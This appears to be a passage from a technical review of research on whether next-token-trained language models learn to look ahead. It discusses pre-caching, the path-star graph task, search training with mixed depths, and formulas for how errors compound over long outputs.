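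No one appears to have published a measurement of the myopia gap on a larger model since then. The trend suggests that pre-caching matters more in today's leading models, but that conclusion extrapolates far beyond the largest model measured, which had 2.8 billion weights.

### Why pre-caching is not yet planning

The gap measures how much worse a network predicts when training does not reward preparing for later tokens. It does not measure how much a particular model prepares, since a model could use a lot of computation for pre-caching and gain little from it overall. Like the loss, the gap is an average over all tokens, so it can be small even if preparation matters greatly at the few tokens that determine whether a plan works.

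A feature that is useless at its position does not prove pre-caching, because the model's weights are shared across positions. A model that learns to compute a feature where it is useful may also compute it where it is not. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and it can happen even under myopic training. They examined a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, whose hidden states represent the board, including squares that don't affect which moves are currently legal. By their measure of influence on the representations of those squares, pre-caching had a 95% interval of 0.55 to 3.05 and circuit sharing had one of 2.93 to 9.91. The useless features therefore seem to result more from circuit sharing than from pre-caching.

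Even clear pre-caching does not amount to backward planning, because it can happen without affecting the choice of any earlier token. In the sine task, the inputs are random, so the model prepares for what comes later but chooses none of the inputs.

Because of teacher forcing, next-token training cannot directly reward choosing a token for its consequences. In the AI Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) calls this training "consequence-blind". The post argues that the training does optimise accuracy over the whole sequence, but on text that does not depend on the model's actions. It adds that this independence no longer holds when models train on AI-generated text.

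Pre-caching may also be largely separate from whether later tokens can be read from hidden states. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and compared the effects on the next prediction and on later ones. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden states. The features that mattered most for later predictions tended to contribute less to these maps. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, although averaging over ordinary text could hide occasional planning.

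The kind of training text also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained to find paths with models trained on strings from a formal grammar. In the grammar models, early hidden states carried steadily less information about tokens further ahead, while in the path-finding models the amount stayed comparatively high.

### How an ideal predictor accounts for the future

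The people who wrote the training text often chose early words with later ones in mind. To predict those early words perfectly, a model has to give the probabilities that result from such choices, even though next-token training does not reward consequences. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) worked out what this requires mathematically in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*.

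An energy-based model gives a score R to each complete sequence and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(sequence) = exp(R of that sequence) ÷ sum of exp(R) over all possible sequences

Such a model takes the whole sequence into account by construction. A next-token model instead scores each candidate for the next token and turns those scores into probabilities in the same way. Blondel and colleagues showed how to convert one into the other exactly. First, write R as a sum of local scores r, one for each token. If only the complete sequence has a score, assign all of it to the last token. Then, for text so far s and candidate token a, the next-token score q is:

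q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(q(s, b)) over every possible next token b

V is the value of reaching a given point, and it combines the scores of all continuations from there. A final token has no continuation, so its q is just r, and one can work backwards from there. Reinforcement learning researchers call this relation the soft Bellman equation, and Blondel and colleagues derived it from the chain rule of probability.

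Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, the goal is to have both in London, and there is time for two actions. Driving first gets a local score of 1 because it moves the truck towards London, while loading the package first gets 0. Driving after loading gets 3, and every other second action gets 0.

| Plan | Total score R | exp(R) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| load, drive | 0 + 3 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
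| load, wait | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| drive, load | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| drive, wait | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

Now compute the first choice one token at a time:

1. After "load", the second actions score 3 and 0, so the value is log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05.
2. After "drive", both second actions score 0, so the value is log(e⁰ + e⁰) = 0.69.
3. The next-token score for "load" is 0 + 3.05 = 3.05, and for "drive" it is 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.
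4. These scores give "load" a probability of 0.80 and "drive" 0.20.

The table gives the same answer, since the two plans that start with "load" have a combined probability of 0.80. The local scores alone would have made "drive" most likely, at 0.73. The ideal next-token predictor ranks "load" first because of what can follow it.

A model can learn this from data without knowing the scores or working backwards. If the training text contains plans in these proportions, about 80% of them start with "load", and the next-token loss is lowest when the model predicts "load" with that probability. Blondel and colleagues proved more generally that, with no limit on the functions a model can represent, the lowest loss under teacher forcing equals the lowest loss of an energy-based model that scores whole sequences.

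In next-token training, however, the scores reflect only how common sequences are in the text, and V sums over all continuations instead of taking the best one. If "drive" had 25 possible second actions, each scoring 0, its value would be log 25 = 3.22, which is higher than the value of "load", even though none of those actions reaches the goal.

Outcome training changes the scores. Developers often combine a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Blondel and colleagues note that the ideal result is again an energy-based model. With a penalty weight of 1, each sequence's new probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If "load, drive" earned a reward of 2 and the other plans earned 0, its probability would rise from 0.76 to 0.96. The probability of starting with "load" would also rise, from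 0.80 to 0.96, although the reward depended only on the complete plan.

### Why training may not find the ideal predictor

Counting first actions works if a model sees the same problem many times. On a new problem, it has to estimate each action's value from what it has learned on others. Calculating the value exactly quickly becomes impractical because ten possible actions over 20 steps produce 10²⁰ sequences. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a next-token model has to include this value in its scores while reading only the text so far, and that their proof leaves out the errors of real networks and training. They confirmed that the two kinds of model reach the same loss, but only with tiny vocabularies and short sequences, where they could compute everything exactly.

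They also proved a bound on the effect of errors in next-token scores. If no score is off by more than ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over sequences, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum sequence length. With errors of up to 0.01 and 100 tokens, the bound is 2, which allows the probabilities of complete sequences to differ by a factor of about seven on geometric average. The bound depends on the worst error after any possible beginning, including beginnings that never occur in the training text.

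Standard next-token models cannot learn some ideal predictors, however well training goes. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Gormley, Eisner and colleagues (2021) point out that these models spend only polynomial time on each symbol, so their computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. They cannot match a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities are harder to compute than that, unless the number of weights grows faster than any polynomial in the length. This is consistent with the proof by Blondel and colleagues, which in effect allows a table with an entry for every possible beginning. One alternative that Gormley, Eisner and colleagues discuss is a model that generates latent variables along with the text. Blondel and colleagues describe written reasoning as latent variables of this kind and leave its effect for future work.

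Blondel and colleagues present their result as a reply to Bachmann and Nagarajan, whom they interpret as calling the next-token objective inherently short-sighted. They conclude that the problem is how hard it is to reach the lowest loss, not the loss itself. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Bachmann and Nagarajan object to what training finds rather than to what next-token probabilities can represent.

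## Where token-by-token training fails to teach looking ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main evidence that training can fail to find good next-token probabilities comes from a puzzle called the path-star task. It uses the same kind of graph as Xu and colleagues' tests of latent planning. The model receives the graph, its centre and the node (point) at the end of one of the equal-length branches, and has to write the whole path from the centre to that node. Only the first move involves a choice, because every later node has just one way onward. A person can solve the puzzle by tracing the branch back from the goal to the centre, but models trained on the task with ordinary next-token training did no better than guessing.

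### The task, token by token

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with node 4 at the centre and three branches:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph. The model receives the graph as a shuffled list of edges (pairs of neighbouring nodes), followed by the centre and the goal. If the goal is 7, one possible training text is:

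`4 5 | 2 7 | 9 1 | 4 8 | 10 6 | 1 3 | 8 2 | 4 9 | 5 10 | / 4 7 = 4 8 2 7`

Each number or separator is one token. The loss covers only the path after the equals sign, because the model could not predict a random graph. Under teacher forcing, the path gives the model four predictions to make:

| Path revealed so far | Correct next token | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 4 | Copy the centre from the question |
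| 4 | 8 | Trace back from the goal: 2 leads to 7, and 8 leads to 2 |
| 4 8 | 2 | Find the edge that starts with 8 |
| 4 8 2 | 7 | Find the edge that starts with 2, or copy the goal |

According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, training on this text goes wrong in two stages. The model first learns to predict each later node by finding the edge that starts with the latest revealed node and copying the other end. This shortcut requires no foresight and works whatever the goal is. They call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

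Once the model has the shortcut, the loss on the later nodes falls almost to zero, and they stop influencing training. The model could otherwise have learned to look ahead by predicting those nodes. To predict 2 from the question alone, it has to take one step back from the goal, and one more step back leads to 8. Now the model can learn the backward search only from predicting 8, and it has to learn all of it at once.

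A single token teaches such a search poorly because it gives no credit for partial progress. If the search takes four operations in a row and the network could learn any of ten operations at each step, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. One wrong operation leads to an unrelated node, so a combination with three correct operations predicts the first node no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the problem is much easier for a network that tends to repeat one operation, which has only ten possibilities to try. Their argument therefore explains why learning might be hard but doesn't prove that it must fail. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, cites Hu and colleagues, who showed that predicting the first node is at least as hard as parity, the task of deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number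 of ones. Parity is notoriously difficult for transformers to learn.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large (a 36-layer model already trained on text), and Mamba, a recurrent network that does not use attention. They generated 200,000 training examples for each graph shape and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that were completely right. Path lengths include the centre.

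| Training | Model | 2 branches, 5 nodes | 2 branches, 20 nodes | 5 branches, 5 nodes | 10 branches, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random branch) | | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Standard | Small transformer | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Reversed path | Small transformer | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 |
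| Reversed path | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Reversed path | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Hidden path | Small transformer | 99.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden path | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Hidden path | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To check for the shortcut, the standard models were given a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. On these graphs, the models followed that branch to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Compounding errors can't explain the failure, because the models went wrong at the first choice and wrote the rest of the path correctly.

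In the reversed version, the model writes the path from the goal to the centre, which in the example is 7, 2, 8, 4. Finding each node then takes a single lookup, and all three models learned the task. This shows that the networks could follow edges and that the examples contained enough information.

The hidden-path version, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call teacherless training, replaces the revealed path with identical dummy tokens. The model must predict every node from the question alone, so it can't use the shortcut. GPT-2 Large learned four of the six graph shapes they tried this way. In one of these runs, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal and later on the earlier ones, as expected if the model was learning to work backwards. Most of the other hidden-path runs failed to fit even their training examples. The method is unreliable, but its successes are good evidence for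 the two-stage account, because the same network learned to predict the first node once the shortcut was gone.

The first node is hard to learn even without the shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy, and it still scored at chance, with 50.2% on the smallest graphs. Frydenlund found the same with a smaller transformer. The shortcut therefore does harm by removing the help that the later nodes could have given, rather than by drawing the network away from a solution it would otherwise find.

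### Small changes that make the task learnable

Some of the difficulty comes from how the task presents the graph. Because of the causal mask, a transformer can pass information only forwards along the edge list. To link "8 2" with "2 7", it needs one rule if "8 2" comes first and another if it comes second. When Frydenlund kept each branch's edges in order but still mixed them with edges from other branches, a standard transformer could learn the task on small graphs. The 2024 paper also proved that a transformer with enough layers can represent a solution even for fully shuffled edges, so the difficulty is in learning one.

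In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund went back to fully shuffled edges and found several other changes that made the task learnable, at least on small graphs, without giving up teacher forcing:

- hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes during training
- choosing the goal from anywhere along the branch, where the original task always uses the end
- mixing branches of different lengths
- training on graphs whose branches fork, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs

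Frydenlund argues that all of these changes work because they break the search into easier parts. In the example, if the goal is 2 instead of 7, the model can find 8 by taking one step back. Once it has learned that step, it only needs to repeat it when the goal is 7. Several of the changes leave the shortcut fully available, so a model can learn to look ahead even when the shortcut remains. On this revision of Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, copying later nodes does serious harm only if nothing else in the training data teaches the intermediate steps.

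Frydenlund also doubts that the task is hard because it requires planning. In one experiment, models first had to write a list matching the first node of each branch with its last node. They learned which nodes belonged in the list and how to sort them, but usually failed to match them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching the two ends of a branch involves following a chain of edges, with no choices to make, so the experiment suggests that following the chain is the hard part. But looking ahead on a path-star graph consists mostly of following such chains, so the failure is still relevant to planning.

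None of these changes worked well on larger graphs, and the largest that Frydenlund tried had five branches or paths of 15 nodes. Training details also mattered. Frydenlund generated new examples throughout training, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan reused a fixed set. Under conditions close to theirs, varying the position of the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

### Learning from a mixture of depths

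The best results on latent search come from training on easy and hard problems together. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on more varied graphs to predict the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to tell the right path from the others.

The mix of lookaheads in the training data made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, the lookahead was usually one or two, and a model trained on these did poorly at a lookahead of five, even though it had seen some such problems in training. The researchers then built a training set in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb did not help. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect at every lookahead in that range.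 Xu and colleagues cite this result more cautiously, as at least 15 steps. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing further.

Saparov and colleagues worked out how the models did it by altering parts of the computation and tracking the effects. The hidden state for each node stores a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges some of these sets. In the example graph, one layer could record that 8 leads to 2 and that 2 leads to 7, and the next could combine these to record that 8 leads to 7. Each merger can double the distance covered, so a few layers are enough for a long path.

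Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved a similar result about what transformers can represent. For any number of layers k from three upwards, they constructed a transformer that looks ahead

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps while it searches. With eight layers, this gives 33 steps, though the network also has to be wider for graphs with more nodes. They proved separately that a two-layer transformer can learn to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backs up to try another. That proof depends on carefully chosen training examples, so it supports the view that the choice of examples matters.

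Even with mixed depths, fewer of Saparov and colleagues' training runs succeeded as the graphs got larger, and making the models bigger did not help. Letting the models write out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, but they still had trouble with larger graphs.

### Training on one depth at a time

Xu and colleagues deliberately trained models with no revealed path to copy from and no easier problems to build on. Each model trained on path-star graphs of a single depth, where depth is the number of edges from the centre to the goal, and predicted only the first node. It therefore had to learn the whole search from that node alone.

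Raw accuracy would be misleading here, because guessing works half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore corrected for chance. With k branches, their score is:

Skill = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Skill is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that picks branches at random. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

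They excluded depth two because it needs no lookahead. If the branch is 4 → 8 → 2 and the goal is 2, the model can find the edge that contains 2 and copy the other node, 8. At depth three, as in the example graph, the model has to link two lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest paths had five nodes including the centre, so those paths already had depth four.

The small transformer, with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, learned depth three with up to five branches but failed completely at depth four. Increasing it to 16 or 32 layers did not help. Its success at depth three is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since they never tested that depth. Among the language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 also got no further than depth three, while the larger Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached depth five. No fine-tuned model learned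 depth six.

Small and large models both first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gave chance accuracy. In successful runs, accuracy then jumped to nearly perfect, as one would expect if a partly correct search barely reduces the training loss. In its failed runs, the small transformer went on to memorize its training graphs.

The limit of five is somewhat uncertain. At that depth, Qwen3-32B learned the task with four or five branches but not with two, three or ten, and GPT-4o learned it with every number of branches except four. Two branches should be no harder than four, so luck probably played a part, and more runs might have raised the limit. The larger models also had few examples to learn from (2,000 for Qwen3-32B and 100 for GPT-4o). Xu and colleagues accept that more data might help, but doubt it would help much because performance falls from nearly perfect to chance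 when the depth increases by one step.

The prompt for GPT-5.4 included three solved examples, and written reasoning was turned off. The model's average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six, and depth seven was the last at which it beat chance. The standard is generous, because a model passes if it does significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches. With ten branches and 100 test problems, 26 correct answers are enough. GPT-5.4's limit of seven therefore shows that it had some ability at that depth, not that it was reliable.

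### Discovering a strategy and executing it

A network may be able to carry out a search that training would never have led it to. Xu and colleagues found direct evidence of this in models fine-tuned only on depth five, which did better than chance at depths up to eight (one passage in the paper implies nine). Models fine-tuned directly on depths six, seven or eight did no better than guessing. The networks were the same, so a lack of capacity cannot explain all the failures at those depths.

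The small transformer is a second example. Xu and colleagues taught it to write the path backwards from the goal, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to answer immediately. With two branches, it learned to solve graphs of depth six without writing any steps, twice the depth it could learn directly. The method did not help on graphs with more branches.

Models can also fail when executing a plan. When the fine-tuned models failed on graphs deeper than those they were trained on, many of their wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, such answers made up 95% of the errors. The model had apparently traced the path back from the goal but stopped before it reached the first node.

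| Training | Deepest success | What mainly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Path-star, one depth, path revealed (Bachmann and Nagarajan) | None (shallowest tested was 4) | Discovery |
| Path-star, one depth, first node only: small transformer (Xu and colleagues) | 3 | Discovery |
| The same: fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 | Discovery |
| The same models, tested on deeper graphs | 8 | Execution |
| Three examples in the prompt: GPT-5.4 | 7 | Unclear |
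| Written steps, gradually removed: small transformer | 6, with two branches | Execution |
| Varied graphs, lookahead 1 to 20 (Saparov and colleagues) | 20 | Size of the graph |
| Path written backwards from the goal: fine-tuned Qwen models | 20 (deepest tested) | No limit found |

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they test different abilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan, like Xu and colleagues, asked whether training can discover a search when it rewards only the finished result. Saparov and colleagues trained their models on problems of every intermediate difficulty, so their result is closer to a measure of what search a network can execute.

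But the two studies differed in more than the mixture of depths. Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times more examples than Xu and colleagues gave their small transformer, and the main models in the Saparov study had no mask, so information could pass both ways along the edge list. Frydenlund's experiments are a better test of the mixture itself. In them, a standard masked transformer that failed on paths of one length learned the task when the lengths varied.

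### Changing what the model has to predict

Another way to find the cause of the failure is to change the training objective. If a network learns to look ahead under a different loss, the standard loss was probably the cause. Hidden-path training is one such test, and researchers have tried several others.

Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict several future tokens at each position. The shortcut gives only the next node, so a model that also has to predict the node after that must link at least two edges. Frydenlund tried several versions, and the best one trained the model to rank all the remaining nodes on the path in order, above every other node in the graph. Models trained this way learned the task more often than models trained with versions that treated the remaining nodes as an unordered set.

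Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trained models with an objective that does not depend on token order. The chain rule can split the probability of a sequence in any order, but standard training uses only left-to-right order. Their "factorization-agnostic" training hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and has the model predict them from the rest. On path-star graphs with two branches, it reached 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for next-token training.

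Kitouni and colleagues also added reversed copies of the sequences to ordinary next-token training, and accuracy stayed at 49%. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, where training on reversed paths succeeded, the model was also allowed to write its answer backwards. In Kitouni and colleagues' experiment, practice at writing the path backwards did not help the model choose the first node when it had to write forwards. They used a different network design for their own objective, which could have confused the comparison, but they report consistent results when they used that design for every objective. The main drawback of their objective is that predicting tokens in every order is harder to learn.

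Two other methods change the computation as well as the loss, so they are weaker diagnostic tests. Hu and colleagues developed the Belief State Transformer partly in response to failures on the path-star task. As Frydenlund describes it, one part of the network processes the text forwards from the beginning and another processes it backwards from the end. The aim is to produce a "belief state", a hidden state with the information needed to predict everything that follows. Standard transformers lack this backward pass over the text, so a better score would not show that the standard loss alone caused the failures.

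*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called latent lookahead. At selected positions, the model feeds its hidden states back into its input for several steps before it chooses the next token. Training compares the result of each step with the corresponding future token. The paper reports that this does substantially better than standard training on mazes, Sudoku and a set of logic questions called ProsQA. The gain might come from predicting further ahead, the additional computation, or both.

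These experiments support the claim that models learn lookahead poorly from the standard loss on this task. They are less useful for choosing a replacement for that loss. Frydenlund argues that the path-star task is poorly suited to comparing new planning methods, because so many minor changes to the data also make it learnable. A new objective may solve the task only by breaking the search into parts, as varying the length of the path does.

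### How far the result applies to natural text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a similar failure could affect storytelling. Suppose a novel opens with a friend's unexplained betrayal, later reveals that he was a double agent, and ends with his information defeating the villain. The writer had to decide that he was a double agent before writing the betrayal. But during training, a model can predict the ending from the revelation just before it, so it may never learn how the betrayal depends on what comes later. They conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary conflicts and then improvise explanations for them. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

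The problem is probably milder in text. The path-star task puts all the evidence of planning into one token, while a novelist usually leaves many hints of what is coming, and each gives the model another chance to learn the connection. Words also have meanings and tend to appear in an informative order, unlike random labels in a shuffled list. Frydenlund (2024) concludes that the failure probably applies to tasks where a model must reconstruct a graph from shuffled edges, and doubts that it applies more generally.

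The path-star graph may be unusually difficult, even compared with other graphs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned to tell almost perfectly which nodes of a grid were connected, but generalized poorly on graphs made of separate chains, which is what a path-star graph becomes when its centre is removed.

Text also contains problems of many depths, so it resembles Saparov and colleagues' mixture more than it resembles training data of a single depth. But if problems that require long lookahead are rare in text, models trained on it may end up like the one trained on random graphs, which handled shallow problems and failed on deeper ones.

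Xu and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, the base version of Qwen3-32B had a skill of 0.14 to 0.30 at depth three, depending on the number of branches. With three examples in the prompt, this rose to between 0.38 and 0.59. At depth five, it performed at chance with or without the examples. Its general training had therefore taught it to link a few facts without writing out the intermediate steps, though not reliably and not for long chains. Some of that ability may have come from synthetic puzzles in the training data rather than from natural text.

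Arithmetic may show a milder version of the failure. In a written sum, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits, so the model has to work out later digits before it writes the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer on three-digit addition and found that it learned from fewer examples when the answer was hidden during training, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. They suspect a form of the same shortcut, since the leading digits of an answer give some information about the later ones. Ordinary next-token training slowed learning here but did not prevent it. This seems more likely to happen with natural text than the complete failure on path-star graphs, although nobody has measured how much lookahead language models fail to learn from text for this reason.

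## From accuracy on each token to success on the whole task

A model that has learned only to copy along a path-star graph still does well on the usual measures of next-token training. Suppose the graph has five branches and each path has five nodes, counting the centre. The model names the centre, guesses the next node, and copies the other three from the edge list. Under teacher forcing, its average accuracy per token is:

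(1 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.84

But it writes the correct path only 20% of the time, almost exactly the success rate of the standard models that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained on graphs of this shape. With paths of 20 nodes, the extra tokens would be easy to predict, so average accuracy would rise to 96% and average loss would fall from 0.32 to 0.08, but the model would still pick the right branch only 20% of the time.

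Token accuracy therefore puts only loose limits on task success. Suppose a task has one correct answer of L tokens, and a model that always writes its most likely token gets a fraction e of them wrong under teacher forcing. Each answer then contains L × e errors on average. Success is lowest if the errors fall on as many different answers as possible and highest if they fall on as few as possible:

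1 − L × e ≤ success ≤ 1 − e

For the path-star model, e is 0.16 and L is 5, so its success rate must be between 20% and 84%. The actual rate is at the lower limit. For answers of 200 tokens, a token accuracy of 99% is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 99%.

### The compounding formula

Getting a single figure requires an assumption about where the errors fall. The usual one is that, as long as everything so far is correct, the model has the same chance e of going wrong at each token. The chance of getting two tokens right is then (1 − e) × (1 − e), and for L tokens it is:

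success = (1 − e)ᴸ

With a per-token error rate of e = 0.01 and a length of L = 200 tokens, the probability of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that at this error rate, the probability halves roughly every 70 tokens.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized the argument in a 2023 post, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He defined e as the chance that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. He wrote that better training can make e smaller but cannot remove the problem, so a solution would require models that do not write one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still making this case in September 2025.

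The worry is older than large language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied programs that learn a task by copying an expert's actions. A program that copies a driver might steer slightly wrong, reach a part of the road the driver never showed it, and then keep making mistakes. Suppose it has a chance e of making its first mistake at each step, and that one mistake can spoil every remaining step. The expected number of mistakes over T steps is then at most e × T(T + 1)/2, so it can grow roughly with the square of T. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, this gives a maximum of about 5 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

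### What the formula assumes

Bachmann and Nagarajan's version of the formula assumes there is one correct answer. If there are several, a token that differs from the recorded one may not be an error, so estimating e from token accuracy gives too high a value. LeCun's definition avoids this problem because it counts a token as an error only if no continuation could make the answer correct. But neither the loss nor token accuracy measures how often that happens. Measuring it requires knowing which partial answers can still lead to a correct one.

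Errors are also not equally likely at every token. For a given average error rate, this unevenness by itself lowers the success rate on the whole answer, because the product of the per-token accuracies is highest when they are all equal. Five tokens that were each right 84% of the time would give a success rate of 42%, about twice that of the path-star model.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, nevertheless base a reply to LeCun on unequal errors. They divide the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which the model can predict from nearby words:

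success ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite research by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens were key. Task performance correlated strongly with perplexity on those tokens (−0.96, where lower perplexity means better prediction) and hardly at all with perplexity on the others. If k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text and e_non, the error rate on the other tokens, approaches zero, the chance of success falls much more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. However, Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark. If key tokens stayed at 9% of the text, k would grow in proportion to the text's length and the chance of success would still fall exponentially.

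Errors can also cluster in particular problems. Suppose a model makes no errors on half its problems and has an error rate of 2% per token on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 51% of 200-token answers without error, compared with the 13% the formula predicts. A success rate above the formula's prediction may therefore mean only that some problems are much easier than others.

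The formula is even less accurate if a model can repair its mistakes. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose the chance of going off track is 0.01 per step and the chance of getting back is 0.1 per step. As the answer gets longer, the probability of being on track levels off at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test against real systems.

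Software that checks each step could have a similar effect. If the checker were perfect and each attempt had an independent 1% chance of error, allowing one retry per step would cut the error rate per step to 0.01% and raise success over 200 steps from 13% to 98%. In planning, though, a checker that tests only whether each action is legal would miss some errors, such as a Sokoban push that follows the rules but makes the level unsolvable.

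### Whether longer sequences must mean more errors

LeCun assumes that e does not depend on sequence length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that under some conditions e must fall as sequences get longer. They studied the same problem as Ross and Bagnell, but with a learner trained on the logarithmic loss, which next-token training also uses. Minimising that loss fits the distribution of complete sequences as well as the individual steps.

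Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result for tokens. If training chooses the best-fitting of N candidate models using n sequences, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

D² ≤ 2 log(N ÷ δ) ÷ n

D is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the model's distribution over complete sequences differs from that of the source of the training data. If a plan validator scores each sequence 1 or 0, the model's success rate is at most D below the source's. Sequence length does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 100,000 sequences and δ = 0.01, D is about 0.02, so the model's success rate would be at most about two percentage points below its source's, regardless of the plans' length.

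The guarantee requires one of the candidates to match the source exactly and the model to use the same weights at every step, as a transformer does. Without shared weights, the bound gets worse with length. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training programs to copy experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The copies did no worse relative to the experts on longer tasks. Experiments with language generation largely agreed, though the results were less clear-cut.

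Errors can build up if no candidate matches the source. Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token training can then choose a model whose D² grows in proportion to length, up to a maximum, even when a much better candidate is available. Any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness. A different statistical method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

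The path-star failures do not contradict the theorem either. Bachmann and Nagarajan's standard models fitted the training graphs perfectly but failed on new ones. A network with millions of weights has so many possible settings that, with 200,000 examples, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The bound is probably too loose for large language models as well. Foster and colleagues therefore refute the claim that errors must compound, but they do not show that errors stay under control in any particular model.

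### Supplying the plan and testing its execution

A model can also choose the right plan but carry it out incorrectly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. They designed a task that tests only execution by giving the model the plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives one or more words as its plan, looks up their numbers, and adds them to a running total.

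If each step succeeds with probability p and mistakes are permanent, the compounding formula gives the number of steps H at which success falls to 50%:

H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

At p = 0.99, H is 69 steps, and at p = 0.999 it is 693. Raising accuracy on a single step by less than one percentage point therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short-task benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

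In their experiments, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without written reasoning, the success rate on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

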